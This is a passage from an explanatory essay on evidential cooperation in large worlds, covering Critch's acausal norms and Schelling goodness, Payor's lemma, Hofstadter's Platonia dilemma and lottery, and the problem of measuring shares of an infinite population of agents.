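For now, estimates of the ratio are personal judgements. Nguyen and Aldred take no joint position and call the ratio "highly contested". Nguyen personally thinks correlation with agents who have other values is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile. According to the FAQ, Oesterheld thinks acting on evidential cooperation is worth as much to his values as multiplying the resources behind them by 1.5 to 5. The corresponding multiple in the million-agent example is about 1.4. It could not exceed 3 in that example even if r_own and r_other were equal, so the top of Oesterheld's range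 also requires larger gains from trade than the example assumes.

An agent that is unsure of the ratio should average each correlation over the possibilities and then compare the averages. Suppose r_own is known to be 0.002, and r_other is either the same or, if an extreme form of DiGiovanni's argument is right, zero. With the payoffs in the example, the agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the correlations are equal is above 34 percent. But the extreme view might also imply a stronger correlation with agents who share the agent's values. If r_own would be 0.02 under that view, the chance of equal correlations has to be above 83 percent. The stronger the agent thinks that correlation would be, the more it has to doubt DiGiovanni's argument to justify cooperating.

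## Inferring a population nobody has observed

An agent that wants to join a compromise needs to know how common each type is and how its own decisions correlate with theirs. Players of the Swedish lottery could learn about their population from each day's winning number. But nobody has observed a civilisation on another world, so an agent must rely on its own case and general arguments about what other civilisations are probably like.

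### Inference from one's own case

In four studies, Ross, Greene and House found that people thought their own responses were relatively common (*The "False Consensus Effect"*). Part of this effect may be sound reasoning, although its name suggests a mistake. Dawes (1999) pointed out that if overall frequencies are evidence about individuals, then an individual is evidence about the frequencies, because correlation is symmetric. This holds even if the individual is oneself.

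Suppose an agent starts out thinking that the share of a population favouring a compromise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and then finds that it favours one itself. It should then expect two thirds of the others to favour one too, as in the uniform population described earlier.

The inference works only if the agent is a fair draw from the population. Humanity may be a fair draw from the civilisations that exist, but it is only one draw. Surveying more humans adds little evidence about other civilisations, because humans share a planet and an evolutionary history.

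Such extra opinions can add little accuracy. Visitors to a Dutch casino chain competed to guess how many objects a giant champagne glass contained, and many guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses and estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging 1.6 to 2.1 guesses from different people. Averaging one person's guesses removes the noise in them but not the bias that affects them all.

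Averaging many people's guesses removes individual biases but not a bias that most people share. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 objects, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278, even though very large guesses distort a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. One person imagining a thousand alien civilisations is like one person making a thousand guesses, so that person's biases remain. Asking a thousand people to imagine them would still leave whatever biases humans share.

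### Shared norms instead of particular partners

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch argued that working out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value, and producing that, is more efficient than starting with particular partners, because it gives many civilisations a reason to reciprocate at once. In the usual story about acausal trade, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, and so on, until they reach a deal. For example, A might make some paperclips in exchange for B giving some animals happy lives. Critch thinks civilisations could also support shared norms, including norms against some kinds of trade. He expects the most widely shared norms to be familiar ones, such as getting consent before entering somebody's home or visiting their planet.

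A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Acausal normalcy* wondered whether its idea was exactly the same as evidential cooperation in large worlds, which also doesn't need simulations. The two ideas overlap but require different information. Oesterheld's compromise depends on what the cooperators value, whereas Critch hopes that some norms are so widely useful that an agent can identify them without knowing anyone's values in detail.

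Critch also proposes replacing nested simulations with proofs, which can avoid the regress that troubled Martin Gardner. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that □x implies x. A result in logic called Payor's lemma then shows that everyone cooperates:

1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well.
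2. So if x is provable, "□x implies x" is provable.
3. By the members' rule, if "□x implies x" is provable, then x is true.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together prove that □x implies x.
5. "□x implies x" is therefore provable.
6. By line 3, x is true.

No member has to simulate another. But line 3 holds only if every member follows the rule, and the proof can use it only if the members can prove that they all do. Programs that can read each other's source code might be able to prove this. An agent that knows only a distribution of types cannot, since a single member with a different rule could make x false. A reviewer of Critch's essay says that searching for proofs is intractable, and that nobody knows how to extend these arguments far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expects some other mathematical justification of superrationality to exist.

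The same reviewer doubts that human moral philosophy is a good guide to acausal norms, because unknown facts about the cosmos may have shaped those norms. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we have yet to discover, and there would then be a norm against spirals that no human had thought of. This possibility doesn't count against the familiar norms, but an agent that followed all of them might still do what other civilisations most object to. It is also unclear whom the norms protect. Other civilisations might consider humans too primitive to count, or might regard us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

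### The Schelling question

A focal point is an option that stands out enough for people who cannot communicate to expect each other to choose it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, and Critch used it to develop his proposal in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). Critch asks readers to imagine agreeing to meet someone in Paris the next day, without setting a time or place, and then losing all phone and internet connections. He expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

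For a multiple-choice question Q and a population P, Critch defines the Schelling question S(P,Q) as what P's most common answer to Q would be if its members answered separately, all tried to give the most common answer, and had common knowledge of this. The definition refers to itself, but Q gives the respondents something to reason about. For example, people might hesitate over whether Asia is big because they don't know what to compare it with, but they would say yes if they were all trying to give the same answer.

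Critch applies this to moral questions with two possible answers, good and bad, and to a population that includes every kind of intelligent civilisation. Here, "stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal. Critch's claim is about which answer most distant beings would give if they were playing this game. He doesn't assume that they are playing it.

### What a larger group can reveal

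Crossing Paris takes time, so people who doubt they have guessed correctly may stay at home. Critch argues that more of them will set out if the group is larger, because the most common answer in a large group is easier to predict. Each player can also expect the others to be more confident, which makes going even more worthwhile. He calls this the Schelling participation effect and says it requires some minimum level of confidence to start.

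The first step of this argument is ordinary statistics. Suppose that each member of a population independently chooses the Eiffel Tower with probability 60 percent and Notre-Dame otherwise. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the tower is the most common choice. The last column is for a player who doesn't know which place is more popular. This player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the population favours the tower by 60 to 40, and a 40 percent chance that it favours Notre-Dame by the same margin.

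| Group size | Player knows that the tower is more popular | Player is 60% sure that it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 55% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 100% | 60% |

Chance differences between members matter less in a larger group, but the player would still need to observe some of the members' choices to learn what kind of population they come from. Critch has put Schelling questions to groups of strangers, whose answers are real samples from a human population. When a person instead imagines how a million aliens would answer, the answers come from that person's own beliefs, so the participation effect can make the person more confident without making the guess more accurate.

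A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its road distances. The commenter also tried the question on Google's AI model Gemini, which answered the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. Critch replied that people belong to several populations with different Schelling answers, and that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing them.

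Experiments have found similar differences between groups. Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), in *Collectivism-individualism*, asked 93 students in Israel and 95 in China to assign circles to squares on a screen, with each student trying to match an unseen partner from the same university. Both groups matched about 52 percent of the time on average, but on one fully symmetrical board the Israeli students matched 74 percent of the time and the Chinese students 49 percent, about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest that Israelis tend to favour items on the right. If the Chinese students split evenly on that board, as their result implies, mixed pairs would have matched half the time.

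People may also fail to anticipate such differences. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a study led by the economist Matthew Jackson found that players in India and the United States were poor at predicting people from the other culture. Critch's cosmic population has no shared history. He thinks this makes its members more likely to settle on very simple and general ideas, which should be easier to guess than a landmark.

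### The argument about stealing

Critch looks for these simple ideas among norms that help civilisations survive and grow. He emphasises scale-invariant norms, which remain useful between groups and between groups of groups. His main example is a norm against stealing. He defines stealing as taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition excludes predators and parasites whose behaviour is a stable part of their surroundings.

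Any civilisation that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them to be, which gives it a reason to oppose stealing. A complex civilisation that openly endorses stealing is much harder to describe, because its members would have to devote so much to guarding what they had. This asymmetry is easy to notice, so each player can expect the others to notice it and to expect the same of everyone else. Critch concludes that "bad" is the Schelling answer to the question of whether stealing is good or bad.

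He concedes that a more complicated argument could overturn this conclusion. In one of his examples, 10 percent of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20 percent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 percent would call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. Humans who understood only the simple reasons might wrongly conclude that the Schelling answer was "bad".

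Some readers of Critch's essay objected that the answer depends on how the question is divided. A civilisation that respects property at home and plunders its neighbours might find it more natural to ask separately about stealing at home and stealing from outsiders, and might answer that the second is good. Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing, at the next scale up. The groups belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through conflict.

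Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, imagined a civilisation of countless agents serving one central superintelligence. They might take each other's resources without asking, because waiting for permission would waste time, and might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch replied that he had arrived at the concept of stealing by studying the boundaries between agents and their environments, not because humans care about it. He added that a question can have a Schelling answer even if few real agents are trying to agree on one. This meets the objection, but it also means the answer may be little evidence of how real agents behave.

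### Selection among civilisations that never meet

Growth can make a norm common even if civilisations have no contact with each other. Suppose two isolated civilisations start at the same size, and one grows by 1 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. After a thousand years, the second will be about 19,000 times as large as the first. Almost all individuals would then live under its norms, but only one of the two civilisations would have them, so how common the norms are depends on which we count. Counting by resources might give yet another answer. A commenter on Critch's essay thought it would give more weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planets.

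Growth favours a norm only if following it helps a civilisation grow. A rule against stealing within the civilisation plausibly helps, but a rule about how to treat civilisations one will never meet doesn't, for the same reason that selection cannot favour cooperation between distant copies. If following the second rule uses up resources, selection will work against it.

Another commenter raised this problem by asking whether stealing from civilisations with no causal connection to one's own is good or bad. The commenter hoped that successful civilisations would extend their norms for dealing with neighbours to such cases, and thought this more likely if power within them was widely distributed and they still had larger scales of coordination to discover. Critch expects that people will eventually adopt a concept of causation under which causal and acausal cases don't need separate treatment.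 Someone asked in a further comment whether anything selects for that concept among civilisations that survive and grow. The argument about stealing doesn't provide a mechanism for such selection, so an agent that relies on it has to assume that norms generalise beyond the situations that produced them.

### Recognising, endorsing and following a norm

Critch distinguishes between recognising that a norm is the Schelling answer, endorsing it, and following it. In one of his examples, 1 percent of the population follows a norm to some degree, 99 percent follows no norm on the matter, and almost nobody follows the opposite norm. The first norm could still be the Schelling answer if its advantages were easy enough to work out. He also recalls communities where most people were having premarital sex, but everyone would have known to answer "bad" if asked to match other people's answers about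 it.

Recognising a norm helps others only if the agent also follows it. If every agent in the public goods game recognised contributing as the Schelling answer but only 1 percent contributed, each would receive 3 cents.

Recognising a focal point also gives a player less reason to act on it in that game than in Paris. People who want to meet gain nothing by going elsewhere, so even a causal decision theorist will go where it expects the others to be. In the public goods game, a causal decision theorist defects whatever it expects the others to do. An evidential decision theorist still needs r to be above about one third to cooperate, and that depends on whether the agents who recognise the norm make similar decisions about following it. Focal points are more useful to agents who have already decided to cooperate and need to choose a compromise, which is how Treutlein hopes to use the Nash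 bargaining solution.

One commenter asked why anyone should act on cosmic Schelling answers at all. The commenter thought that if the question were whether to follow those answers or one's own moral sense, the Schelling answer would be to follow one's own moral sense. Critch found this reasonable and said he would argue strongly only for treating cosmic norms as one consideration among others.

### Averaging everyone's guesses

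The Schelling answer depends on which beings belong to the population, and different people will imagine different populations. Critch suggests reducing this dependence by starting with a distribution D over possible minds, asking which distribution each mind would consider suitably general, and averaging their answers to get a new distribution, D′. The same process is then repeated with D′, and so on. He thinks it more likely than not that anyone who chooses D in good faith will find that "stealing is bad" is the Schelling answer at every stage.

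A commenter worried that this process might end in a "solipsistic attractor", a distribution dominated by agents who think that only they exist. Other agents can give weight to solipsists, who give none in return, so weight can accumulate on the solipsists. The commenter also thought some agents would settle on a crude view of who exists because they considered it risky to think hard about the question.

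Suppose, for example, that open-minded agents think half of all agents are solipsists, while solipsists think everyone is. If D contains only open-minded agents, then D′ is half solipsists, the next distribution is three quarters solipsists, and after ten rounds solipsists make up 99.9 percent. If open-minded agents gave solipsists only 1 percent of the weight, the distribution would still approach all solipsists, but more slowly. If solipsists also gave open-minded agents 1 percent, however, it would settle at an even split. Very small differences in what agents believe about each other can therefore determine the result.

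Critch replied by questioning whether solipsism helps civilisations survive, since they tend to do better when their members recognise that others exist and do useful things. This is a reason to expect few solipsists at the start, but it doesn't stop the averaging from favouring them, because the example started with none.

### When the number of agents matters

In the public goods game, the multiplier r that an agent needs in order to cooperate hardly changes once the group has more than a hundred members. Other games, such as Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, require a good estimate of the group's size. In that dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers $1 billion to anyone who sends back their name, as long as exactly one of them does. The twenty cannot communicate or agree to share the money. If they all make the same choice, whether to reply or stay silent, nobody wins.

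Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular side comes up. If N players each reply with probability p, the chance of exactly one reply is

Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

This is highest when p is 1/N. With 20 players it is 0.38, and with very large numbers it is still about 0.37.

If 200 players each reply with probability 1/20, as if there were only 20 of them, they will send ten replies on average, and the chance of exactly one is about 0.0004. Overestimating the number does less harm. If 20 players each reply with probability 1/200, the chance is 0.09. Players who thought 20 and 200 equally likely would do best to reply with a probability of about 1 in 156, which would give them an average chance of 0.23. A Poisson game would not remove the difficulty, because its players know the expected size of the population.

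In June 1983, Hofstadter announced a lottery in *Scientific American* in which superrational readers would have had to guess the size of a real population. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. In September, after entries had closed, he published his own estimate. The magazine's circulation was about a million. He guessed that a tenth of those people had done more than glance at his June column and that a tenth of these had read it carefully, which left 10,000 potential players. Each should then have entered once with a probability of about 1 in 6,667, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. If 100,000 people had used the same probability, the expected prize would have been about $72,000. That loss is large, but much smaller than in the Platonia dilemma, because an extra entry reduces the prize without cancelling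 it.

More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Some claimed so many entries that the prize was effectively zero, as Hofstadter had expected. Knowing exactly how many people had read the column would not have helped a superrational reader, because so few of the others reasoned the same way.

### Shares of an infinite population

Some of the theories behind evidential cooperation in large worlds imply that there are infinitely many agents. The share of them who do something may then have no definite value. Suppose that the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that the even-numbered ones are copies of the agent making the decision, and that the odd-numbered ones always defect. Counting in the usual order, the share of copies approaches one half. But we could also count three odd numbers for each even one:

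1, 3, 5, **2**, 7, 9, 11, **4**, 13, 15, 17, **6**, …

Every agent still appears exactly once, but the share of copies now approaches one quarter. In the public goods game, an evidential decision theorist should cooperate if the share of copies is above one third. It should therefore cooperate under the first ordering and defect under the second, even though both orderings contain the same agents.

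Choosing an agent at random doesn't solve the problem, because equal probabilities can't add up to one here. They would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero. Decision correlation is defined in terms of a randomly chosen agent, so it is undefined here until somebody supplies an ordering or a measure, which is a rule for weighting agents or groups of agents differently.

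Philosophers who study infinite ethics have proposed counting what lies within a region of space and then letting the region expand without limit. If agents are spread similarly throughout space, the share of each kind of agent will approach the same value from any starting point. This doesn't work for separate universes with no distances between them. In eternal inflation, new universes form so quickly that the result depends on how one cuts off the count. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

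Another approach is to give every agent a weight, so that the weights add up to one. In the many-worlds interpretation, the probabilities of quantum mechanics can serve as weights for the branches. The Solomonoff prior, which the commenter on solipsism had in mind, gives more weight to things that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight, so an agent whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The weights depend partly on the choice of programming language, and it isn't obvious that agents who are easier to describe should count for more.

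An agent could also start from probabilities, as Treutlein does in a model with finitely many universes. If each universe independently has the same chance of containing a given type, then as more universes are counted, the share containing that type will almost certainly approach that chance, as long as the order of counting is fixed without looking at the types. The trick with odd and even numbers then fails because a universe's number is unrelated to who lives there. But the agent still needs a way to determine the probabilities.

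Giving less weight to agents who are further away can also produce definite shares. But each agent would then give most weight to its own surroundings, so agents in different places would calculate different compromises. Treutlein showed that agents who use different weights can miss out on gains that would have benefited all of them.
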